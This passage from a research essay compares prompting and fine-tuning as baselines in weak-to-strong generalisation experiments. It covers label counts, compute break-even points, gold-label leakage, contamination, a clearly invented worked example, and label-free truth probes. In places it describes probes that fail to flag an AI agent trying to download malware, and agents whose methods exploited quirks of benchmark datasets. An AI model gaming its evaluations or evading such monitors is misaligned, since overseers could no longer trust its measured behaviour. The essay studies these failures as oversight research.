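| Fine-tuning | 52.8% | 69.7% |
| Fine-tuning on prompts that contain examples | 68.7% | 78.7% |

Prompting wins with 30 labels and fine-tuning wins with 150. The models with 2 and 27 billion parameters showed the same reversal.

If a researcher had compared fine-tuning on 150 labels with a prompt based on only 30, fine-tuning would have led by 12.6 points. That lead can be broken down in two ways. Adding the extra labels to the prompt first lowers accuracy by 0.5 points, and then switching to fine-tuning raises it by 13.1. Switching to fine-tuning first lowers accuracy by 4.3 points, and then adding the labels raises it by 16.9. Depending on the order, fine-tuning appears to add 13.1 points or subtract 4.3. The lead reflects both the extra labels and the different way of learning from them, and no single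 comparison can separate the two effects.

Weak-to-strong experiments often give fine-tuning more labels than prompting. Burns and colleagues compare prompting with five weakly labelled examples to fine-tuning on half a dataset, and *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) puts four examples in the prompt but fine-tunes on the whole weakly labelled set. If fine-tuning does better in such a test, the cause may be the training, the extra labels or both. As noted earlier, extra weak labels may even hurt performance.

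Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, give a theoretical version of the same point. They measure a method by how many bits it saves when encoding the correct answers to new questions, which rewards putting a high probability on the right answer. If G is the largest saving that the data allow, then on average

$$\text{saving} = G - \text{storage loss} - \text{decoding loss}.$$

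Storage loss is the useful information in the data that a method doesn't retain, and decoding loss is the useful information it retains but doesn't use. A prompt that contains all the data has no storage loss. Fine-tuning can't save more than G, so its lead over such a prompt can't exceed the prompted model's decoding loss. If the prompt contains only five of several thousand examples, its storage loss includes whatever the missing examples would have added, and fine-tuning's maximum possible lead grows by that amount. These quantities are measured in bits, so they don't translate directly into points of accuracy.

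Prompting and fine-tuning can be combined, as the table's last row shows. Bornschein and colleagues trained the model on questions preceded by solved examples, then gave it examples again at test time. This clearly beat both usual methods. The kind of fine-tuning matters too, since LoRA scored 59.1% with 30 labels, slightly ahead of prompting.

### Equal data, different generalisation

Controlled studies disagree about which method works better on unfamiliar questions. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught 18 models invented grammars, so that no model could have seen the data before. With the same number of example strings, fine-tuning was usually better than in-context learning at recognising new strings from the same grammar. When the researchers altered the grammar, the two methods did about equally well.

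Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found a large advantage for prompting. One of their datasets described fictional celebrities. For the celebrities in the test, the name always came before the description in the dataset, and the model had to give the name when shown the description. Gemini 1.5 Flash was almost perfect with the whole dataset in its prompt, and almost always wrong after fine-tuning on it.

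Lampinen and colleagues closed the gap by using more computation, without collecting new data. They put the existing data in a prompt, had the model write out reversed statements and other inferences, and added these to the training set. Fine-tuning then did about as well as prompting on the celebrity test and better on some others. A comparison with equal data can therefore favor either method, depending on how much computation goes into preparing the data.

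In these experiments, models learned facts and grammars, while most weak-to-strong tasks require a judgement the model can often already make. Mosbach and colleagues' sentence task is closer to those tasks, and fine-tuning did as well as prompting or better on it for most sizes. I would not assume that any of the three results holds for weak labels without a new test.

### Inputs, answers and reasoning

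The inputs in a weakly labelled dataset can be useful even without their labels. In *Zero-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), which uses a form of the bootstrapping described earlier, prompting a model with examples it had labelled itself worked about as well as prompting it with gold-labelled examples. So if the student trains on 5,000 weakly labelled inputs, a matched prompting baseline should have access to the same 5,000 inputs without the labels.

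Prompted and fine-tuned models can also differ in how they give their answers. Researchers often fine-tune with a classification head, a new output layer with one score per label. A randomly initialised head starts with no information about what each label means. With 16 examples, Mosbach and colleagues got better results by training the model's existing next-word probabilities instead. A prompted model that writes freely can also give an invalid answer, which a head cannot. Bertsch and colleagues dealt with both problems by starting the head from the model's existing weights for the label words and restricting the prompted model to valid labels. Guo and Yang train the student to write the weak label as text, so a prompted model can easily answer in the same form.

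The comparison should also match whether each model reasons before answering. A student fine-tuned on bare labels learns to answer immediately, so a prompted model that reasons first has an advantage unrelated to supervision. The student has the advantage if it trains on written solutions and the prompted model must answer immediately. Combining several prompts also favors prompting, unless the experimenter combines several students too. Liu and colleagues describe a version that puts each example in a separate prompt and multiplies the resulting probabilities. It tends to beat a single long prompt but takes about twice the computation.

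### What training and prompting cost

A standard rule of thumb puts the cost of reading a token at about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token costs about 6, because working out how to adjust the weights takes roughly twice as much computation as reading. Suppose a model with N parameters trains on n examples of L tokens each, for E passes through the data (epochs), and the alternative is a prompt with k examples of the same length. Then

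$$\frac{\text{cost of training}}{\text{cost of reading the prompt once}} = \frac{6N \cdot nLE}{2N \cdot kL} = \frac{3En}{k}.$$

For a model with N parameters, fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of 200 tokens for two epochs means training on 2 million tokens, which takes 12 million × N operations. Reading a 32-example prompt means reading 6,400 tokens, which takes 12,800 × N. Training therefore takes as much compute as reading the prompt about 940 times. Both methods also have to read the question, so that compute cancels out. Prompting uses less compute overall for fewer than about 940 questions, but a test set of 1,000 is large enough that fine-tuning uses less.

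The break-even point moves a great deal when the details change:

| Change to the example | Questions before fine-tuning is cheaper |
|---|---|
| None | about 940 |
| All 5,000 examples in the prompt | 6 |
| 20 training runs instead of one | about 19,000 |
| Stored prompt tokens cost a tenth as much | about 9,400 |
| Stored prompt tokens cost only attention (7 billion parameters) | about 125,000 |

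The last two rows cover caching, in which the model processes the examples once and reuses the stored results for every question. The rule of thumb leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. It therefore implies that cached examples add no compute after the first question, so fine-tuning would always use more compute in total than prompting. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers of width 4,096, attention to 6,400 stored tokens adds about a quarter to the compute for each new token. With 80,000 stored tokens, the length of the longest prompts that Bertsch and colleagues used, each new token takes about four times as much compute as it would without them.

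Commercial prices depend on whether input is cached. *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (2026), which calculates break-even points between pairs of prompts, prices cached input at a tenth of the normal rate. To qualify for the discount, a prompt must reach a minimum length, which *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) gives as 1,024 tokens at OpenAI and Anthropic and 4,096 at Google. Five examples of 200 tokens each would fall just short of the lower minimum.

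Searching for a good prompt also uses compute. Ignoring attention, testing 16 prompts, each with 32 examples, on 1,000 questions per prompt takes nearly as much compute as 18 training runs without caching, but only about half a training run with caching. An experimenter who counts the tuning runs has to count the prompt tests too.

Making the weak labels takes little extra compute if the supervisor is a small model. If it has a tenth of the student's parameters and trains for two epochs on 5,000 gold-labelled examples, its training takes 10% of the compute used to train the student, and labelling the student's 5,000 examples takes less than another 2%. A prompt with weak labels needs the same trained supervisor, so only the labelling differs, which moves the break-even point by about 16 questions. Other ways of making labels can take far more compute, such as coherence maximization, where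 it grows with the square of the number of examples. If people are the supervisors and each label takes a minute, the 5,000 labels for fine-tuning take 83 hours and the 32 for a prompt take about half an hour, so the difference in compute may hardly matter by comparison.

### Labels, total compute or cost per question?

Ghosh and colleagues matched only the data, not the total computation, because prompting and fine-tuning use computation at different times. A matched total would depend on how many questions the experimenter asked and whether the prompt was cached, neither of which affects what the model learns from a label. Matching computation still has some appeal, because it seems the strictest standard and the results of Lampinen and colleagues show that extra computation can improve accuracy without new data. But prompting can't always make use of more computation. When Ghosh and colleagues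 repeated the examples in a prompt, which is roughly equivalent to training for more epochs, performance got worse.

Matching cost at a stated number of questions makes sense for someone choosing a system to run. A company can reasonably pay for training if it expects a million questions a month, but probably shouldn't if it expects 200. The result depends on prices and caching, though, so it can change even when how well each method learns does not.

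Labels are the natural thing to match in weak-to-strong research, because the experiments treat good supervision as scarce. Giving both methods the same weak labels and inputs isolates S − K, the advantage of training on weak labels over putting them in a prompt. The zero-shot baseline should still have no labels.

Giving both methods the same labels can make their compute very unequal. If every training example goes into the prompt, fine-tuning uses less total compute after only 3E questions without caching, or six in the example. That is a good reason to report compute alongside accuracy, but not to withhold labels from the prompt. A more serious difficulty is that the labels may not all fit. At 200 tokens each, 5,000 examples come to a million tokens, and a model that accepts 128,000 has room for at most 640 of them. The experimenter can then compare both methods at 640 labels or fewer,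 and separately measure what fine-tuning gains from the rest. The comparison needs several label counts in any case, because the better method can change between 30 labels and 150.

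## What does a fair comparison look like in practice?

A comparison is easier to trust if the experimenters write down its rules before they see any test scores. The steps below list the lessons so far in the order experimenters would apply them. In these steps, an "arm" is one method run under fixed rules.

1. State the question, and name the baseline that answers it.
2. List every use of gold labels, including those that went into building the dataset or into a borrowed prompt.
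3. For each arm, fix how many variants it may try and the rule for choosing among them.
4. Run zero-shot prompting, a random-label prompt, a weak-label prompt, a bootstrapped prompt filled with the model's own labels, fine-tuning on weak labels, and both methods with gold labels as ceilings. Match the data as closely as the methods allow.
5. Freeze every prompt and every student, then score them all on the test set once.
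6. Report the spread over prompts and training runs, and what each arm cost.

If researchers used gold labels to choose anything in step 3, the comparison also needs an arm that trains on those labels. Zhu and colleagues recommend this for any weak-label method that needs extra gold labels. They also recommend reporting how many gold labels a few-shot method needs to match the weak-label method's performance.

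Shrivastava and colleagues ran most of these arms side by side. They had no weak supervisor, so the two weak-label arms are missing.

### What belongs on the list of gold labels

An experiment can use gold labels in more ways than most experimenters would expect. Burns and colleagues used them to train the supervisors and the ceiling models and to measure accuracy, all of which the setup requires. They also used them to balance the data. Wherever one answer made up more than 55% of a dataset, they dropped examples at random until the two answers were equally common. Someone with no gold labels couldn't balance the data this way, and balanced data helps any method that assumes an even split.

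Papers can also be vague about what they held out. Burns and colleagues write in a footnote that they held out about half of the language tasks while developing their methods, but their appendix implies that they held out 14 of 22. The difference is small, but a list of the held-out tasks, written in advance, would have removed the ambiguity.

Training data can give a student outside help even without labels. Burns and colleagues first trained a student on chatbot replies, without preference labels, and they point out that humans or stronger models may have written some of those replies. The student could therefore have learned abilities from the text that a weak supervisor could not have supplied.

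Other knowledge, such as the weak labels' error rate, is harder to classify. Zhu and colleagues note that an experimenter who knows this rate can use it to set some training options. An estimate of the rate is fair to use if it comes from past experience with the supervisor, but it belongs on the list if it comes from checking the weak labels against gold ones.

### A test set that nobody has practised on

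Even a method that is scored only once can have adapted to the dataset long before the final test. Wen and colleagues gave their AI agents two kinds of test question, some like the training data and some deliberately different. The different mathematics questions came from a well-known competition, and the different code questions were harder problems. Methods that exploited quirks of the mathematics and coding datasets still did well on both kinds, so Wen and colleagues conclude that a method needs testing on entirely new datasets. A fair comparison should therefore include at least one dataset that played no part in developing either the prompt or the training method.

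A fair comparison should report costs in the same units for both sides. Anthropic puts the cost of the agents' work at about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, but describes the human baseline as seven days' work by two researchers. Readers can't tell how much computing the human researchers used.

### An invented dataset from start to finish

This example's dataset and results are invented. The task is to judge whether a one-sentence summary of a flat's lease is accurate. There are 10,000 summaries, half of them accurate. The experimenters use 2,000 with gold labels to train a weak supervisor, which is right 71.0% of the time. They set aside 3,000 for training the student, 1,000 for validation and 4,000 for the final test.

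Suppose they start with a naive comparison. They write one zero-shot prompt, which scores 68.0%. They then fine-tune the student on the weak labels with several learning rates and seeds, repeatedly check each run against the validation set's gold labels, and report the best score, 84.1%. Supervision appears to add 16.1 points. The strong ceiling is 87.0%, so PGR is 13.1/16, or 0.82.

The table corrects one fault at a time.

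| Correction (invented data) | Student | Zero-shot prompt | Value of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive comparison | 84.1% | 68.0% | +16.1 |
| Score both on the unused test questions | 82.6% | 68.0% | +14.6 |
| Average five training runs instead of taking the best | 81.5% | 68.0% | +13.5 |
| Choose the learning rate and stopping point with weak labels | 79.4% | 68.0% | +11.4 |
| Average 20 prompts instead of using the first draft | 79.4% | 71.2% | +8.2 |
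| Calibrate the prompted model's answers, without labels | 79.4% | 73.0% | +6.4 |

The true gain over zero-shot prompting is well under half the apparent gain. The student's inflated score and the neglected prompt each account for about half of the 9.7-point difference, though neither fault alone would have looked serious in a paper.

The experimenters now run the remaining arms. For each tuned arm, they try up to 20 variants and choose the one that best agrees with the kind of label the arm learns from, so only the gold ceilings use gold labels for validation. The random-label prompt uses the wording chosen for the weak-label prompt. A prompt has room for 500 examples, so they also fine-tune on 500 weak labels. To account for chance in the supervisor's training, they train it five times and run each weak-label arm once with each version.

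| Arm (invented data) | Mean accuracy | Range | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, 20 prompts | 73.0% | 69.2–76.8 | 4 |
| Prompt with 500 random labels | 75.2% | 73.0–77.1 | 4 |
| Prompt with 500 weak labels | 77.4% | 75.6–79.1 | 8 |
| Prompt with 500 of the model's own labels | 77.8% | 76.2–79.4 | 11 |
| Fine-tuning on 500 weak labels | 76.9% | 75.4–78.2 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on 3,000 weak labels | 79.4% | 77.9–80.8 | 32 |
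| Fine-tuning on 3,000 of the model's own labels | 78.6% | 77.1–80.0 | 35 |
| Prompt with 500 gold labels | 81.0% | 79.9–82.1 | 8 |
| Fine-tuning on 3,000 gold labels (strong ceiling) | 87.0% | 86.3–87.6 | 32 |

The 6.4-point gain over zero-shot prompting now splits into four parts. Format and example inputs add 2.2 points, and the information in 500 weak labels adds another 2.2. Training on those 500 labels instead of showing them in the prompt loses 0.5. The other 2,500 labels, which did not fit in the prompt, add 2.5.

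The 6.4-point gain has a standard error of about 1.0, which accounts for random variation in the prompts, training runs and test questions, so the gain is clearly real. The 0.5-point loss has a standard error of about 1.1, so it could easily be due to chance.

The row for fine-tuning on the model's own labels casts the most doubt on the value of the weak supervisor. Both students had the same inputs and the same amount of training, and differed only in the source of their labels. The student trained on the supervisor's labels scored 0.8 points higher, with a standard error of about 1.0. Its PGR was 0.53, compared with 0.48 for the student trained on its own labels. The experimenters can claim that fine-tuning on 3,000 weak labels beats a typical zero-shot prompt by about 6 points, but not that the student needed the supervisor.

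### No gold labels, or equal gold labels

In the comparison above, neither method may use gold labels to choose anything. A different design gives both methods the same gold labels and tuning budget. For example, each method could choose among its 20 variants using the gold labels of the 1,000 validation examples.

| Invented data | No gold labels for either | Equal gold tuning for both |
|---|---|---|
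| Zero-shot prompt | 73.0% | 76.1% |
| Prompt with 500 weak labels | 77.4% | 79.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 3,000 weak labels | 79.4% | 81.5% |
| Fine-tuning minus zero-shot | +6.4 | +5.4 |
| Fine-tuning minus weak-label prompt | +2.0 | +2.2 |

When settings are chosen without gold labels, the comparison estimates how well a method would perform in deployment on a task that has only weak labels. A gain is strong evidence for the method because it already reflects any loss from poorly chosen settings. A failure is harder to interpret, since the method may work well with settings that the experimenters had no way to find.

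Equal gold tuning estimates how well each method can perform with well-chosen settings. If fine-tuning still can't beat prompting, better rules for choosing settings are unlikely to change that. If it wins only with gold tuning, the method has potential, but nobody yet knows how to achieve that result without gold labels. However, the same labels may not help both methods equally. The same 1,000 labels added 3.1 points to the zero-shot prompt and 2.1 to the student, and they might have added more to the student if its settings had varied more.

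Equal gold tuning also calls for the extra arm, fine-tuning on the gold labels themselves. With settings fixed in advance, fine-tuning on the 1,000 gold labels alone scores 84.0%, which beats everything in the table. Training on the weak labels first and then on the gold ones, the baseline Zhu and colleagues proposed, scores 84.6%. So anyone who had 1,000 gold labels would do best to train on them, and the weak labels would add 0.6 points. The 81.5% is still evidence of how well weak supervision can work, but no one should use the method that produced it.

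I think weak-to-strong research should mainly use the design without gold labels, with equal gold tuning as a supplement, because the field is about tasks for which gold labels don't exist.

### Why gold labels are allowed at all

Both designs still need gold labels for the final test. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will have gold labels for tasks that people can't evaluate, but they allow their use in today's experiments "for scientific and evaluation purposes". Without these labels, researchers couldn't establish the strong ceiling, calculate PGR, or distinguish a student that had learned the task from one that had copied its supervisor.

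That is a good argument for using gold labels to measure results, but not for using them to choose methods, and the two are hard to separate. Each time Burns and colleagues kept an idea because it had scored well against gold labels, they were using those labels to choose a method. Holding out their largest model and many of the datasets reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because an idea that works on eight language benchmarks will probably work on similar ones.

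Gold labels, even in a holdout, only show how well a method works on tasks that have gold labels. Burns and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can reliably estimate a student's errors without any labels. Until someone can, applying a result to tasks that people can't judge means assuming that those tasks resemble the benchmarks in the ways that affect how well the method works.

### Tasks the model has already seen

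One difference may be the leakage mentioned in the first section, where pretraining text already contains people's answers to similar questions. Burns and colleagues consider this highly likely for SciQ, a set of simple science questions. A future model might instead acquire superhuman abilities indirectly, for example through reinforcement learning, which could make them harder to bring out.

Their conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning rests on the intuition that prompting should work especially well when the question and its answer resemble text to which the model assigns high probability. Fine-tuning can change how the model uses its knowledge, so it may depend less on whether the training data presented the task in that form. They left testing the conjecture to future work.

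In the invented example, suppose pretraining text about leases had raised the zero-shot score by 5 points and the student's by 2. On a similar task without such text, the gain from supervision would be 9.4 points instead of 6.4.

There is indirect evidence for part of the conjecture. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) compared datasets released before and after each model's training data cutoff. They tested 12 models, including five from the GPT-3 series, on 16 classification datasets. The dataset was older than the cutoff in 136 of the 192 model-dataset pairs and newer in the other 56. Prompted models beat the majority baseline, which always gives the most common answer, significantly more often on the older datasets, both zero-shot and few-shot. On datasets with no sign of contamination, the models rarely beat that baseline by a statistically significant margin.

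The newer datasets might have been harder. To check this, Li and Flanigan looked at the accuracy of fine-tuned models on the same datasets and found no relationship with release year (R² = 0.001). They used these models only to measure difficulty, and didn't fine-tune the 12 models that they prompted. So although a dataset's age affected prompting and not fine-tuning, as the conjecture predicts, their results can't show whether contamination would have helped the prompted models just as much after fine-tuning.

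The link between contamination and accuracy was also inconsistent. Vicuna, a chat model made by fine-tuning LLaMA, had 33 examples of one inference task in its fine-tuning data and scored 10.6 points higher than LLaMA on that task. But it also gained 10.3 points on a question-answering dataset for which Li and Flanigan found no examples. All these models are weak by today's standards, so we can infer little about current models from their poor results on uncontaminated tasks.

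Fine-tuning depends on pretraining too. Yao and colleagues prove, in a simplified mathematical setting, that a randomly initialised student learns almost nothing about a hard task, even from gold labels. Pretraining has to bring the student fairly close to the right answer before weak labels can improve it further. In their theory, the student needs a useful internal representation, which it could have without seeing the task's questions and answers.

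In one experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label pictures for a much stronger vision model that had learned from images without any labels. The stronger model became considerably more accurate than AlexNet. Its pretraining included no classification labels that could have leaked, so weak labels can bring out an ability that the model never saw demonstrated. However, the model couldn't be prompted, so there is no prompting score to compare with its fine-tuned accuracy.

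The other difference Burns and colleagues describe is that future models will be better at imitating human errors, which would make fine-tuning look too good today. The two effects bias the results in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either well enough to say which is larger.

### Misleading features

Benchmarks may also be easier than real tasks. Canavan and colleagues identified three ways in which real tasks could be harder and built test data for each. They tested zero-shot, random-label and bootstrapped prompts, along with several kinds of probe, which are simple classifiers that compute a truth score from the model's internal activations. Most of the probes used no labels. One of these, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the activations along which a claim marked true and the same claim marked false get confident, opposite scores. They trained another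 probe on gold labels from the much easier task of comparing the sizes of numbers.

In the first kind of test data, a feature other than truth is prominent. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) had already proved that arbitrary features can satisfy CCS's requirement of opposite scores, so the requirement doesn't single out knowledge. In experiments, unsupervised methods seemed to pick up whichever feature was most prominent.

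In the mathematics problems described earlier, a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers lowered most methods' scores by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most methods' scores by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The harm seems to depend on how much the feature matters to the model.

Clear instructions didn't solve the problem seen earlier with political statements, which most methods judged by the speaker's leaning. When the task was to decide whether online comments were sexually explicit, the answers from every method except the bootstrapped prompt tracked toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely.

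On data like this, random-label and bootstrapped prompts, which do well on ordinary benchmarks, would be weaker baselines. Weak labels could help more, but only if the supervisor isn't misled in the same way, and a small model or a tired person might also defer to the professor.

### One-sided data

The second problem is imbalance, because someone looking for malicious code will usually have many harmless examples and very few malicious ones, or none. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands issued by an AI agent. In some, the agent did only its assigned job, and in others it also tried to download and run malware. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of the training set.

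In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. Guessing gives 0.5. With 99% or 100% safe training data, no method got above 0.75 except the probe trained on number comparisons, which never saw the unbalanced data. That probe reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.67 with the 8-billion one. Results were already poor with balanced data, which they attribute to distracting features such as answer length.

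Imbalanced training data didn't always make CCS worse. On mathematics, CCS did clearly worse when every training solution was right, but as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong, which surprised the researchers.

A bootstrapped prompt can contain many wrong labels if it assumes balanced classes and the data are unbalanced. In one version, Shrivastava and colleagues filled the prompt with the model's 64 most confident "true" answers and 64 most confident "false" ones, out of 512. If only 1% of 512 command sequences were malicious, there would be about five malicious sequences, so at least 59 of the 64 examples labelled "malicious" would be wrong. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss has a similar weakness, because its threshold is set so that half of each batch counts as true. An experimenter who expects unbalanced data in practice has to test both methods on unbalanced data.

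### Questions without an answer

Some questions have no right answer, or none that the model could know. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the mathematics very high or very low truth scores and the opinions something in between. Write G for the mathematics scores, P for the political ones and μ for their means. The measure of relative confidence is

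$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}.$$

Relative confidence is 50% if the scores for mathematics and politics have the same distribution, and 94% if their means are equal but the variances are 4 for mathematics and 0.25 for politics. No method without gold labels for the task reached 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics. Some methods had learned to tell mathematics from politics, which also lowers relative confidence. The bootstrapped prompt ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

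Accuracy can't reveal this fault, because opinions have no gold labels. A comparison meant to predict performance on very hard questions should therefore also report how confident the prompted and fine-tuned models are on questions that neither should be able to answer.

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One combined up to 256 probes, and the other trained a single probe on both the unlabelled task and the easy labelled one. Some combinations avoided the political trap but not the toxicity one, and no method worked reliably on all three problems. They warn that such failures would go unnoticed on a real task, because nobody would have the labels needed to detect them. Their results show that the prompting side of a comparison can change a great deal on harder data, but they included no fine-tuned students, so the results can't show how the difference between prompting and fine-tuning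 changes.

### Checking that study against the list

The study by Canavan and colleagues is also a good test of the gold-label list, because they set out to compare methods that work without gold labels and were open about their choices. Three of the list's entries appear in their study.

They filtered the mathematics data so that each question had one correct and one incorrect solution, which requires gold labels. For the probes, they used the layer of the model where CCS worked best on the unmodified mathematics problems. That choice probably favours CCS over the other probes on mathematics. On the other datasets it could have helped or hurt, since the best layer for arithmetic may not be the best for spotting malware.

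Finally, an unsupervised probe finds a direction but doesn't identify which end means "true". Canavan and colleagues picked the end that gave the higher AUROC. This choice uses only one bit of information from the gold labels, but it can turn an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8. Prompts don't get this help, because the words "True" and "False" already fix the direction. The reported comparison is therefore biased toward the probes. The main conclusion still holds, since the probes failed even with this advantage.

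A weak-to-strong experiment could avoid the problem by using its weak labels. One of the AI agents in the study by Wen and colleagues did this by choosing the end of a CCS probe that agreed with the supervisor more often. If the probe and the supervisor are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, they agree on 58% of examples, and 400 weak labels would be enough to pick the correct end more than 99% of the time.
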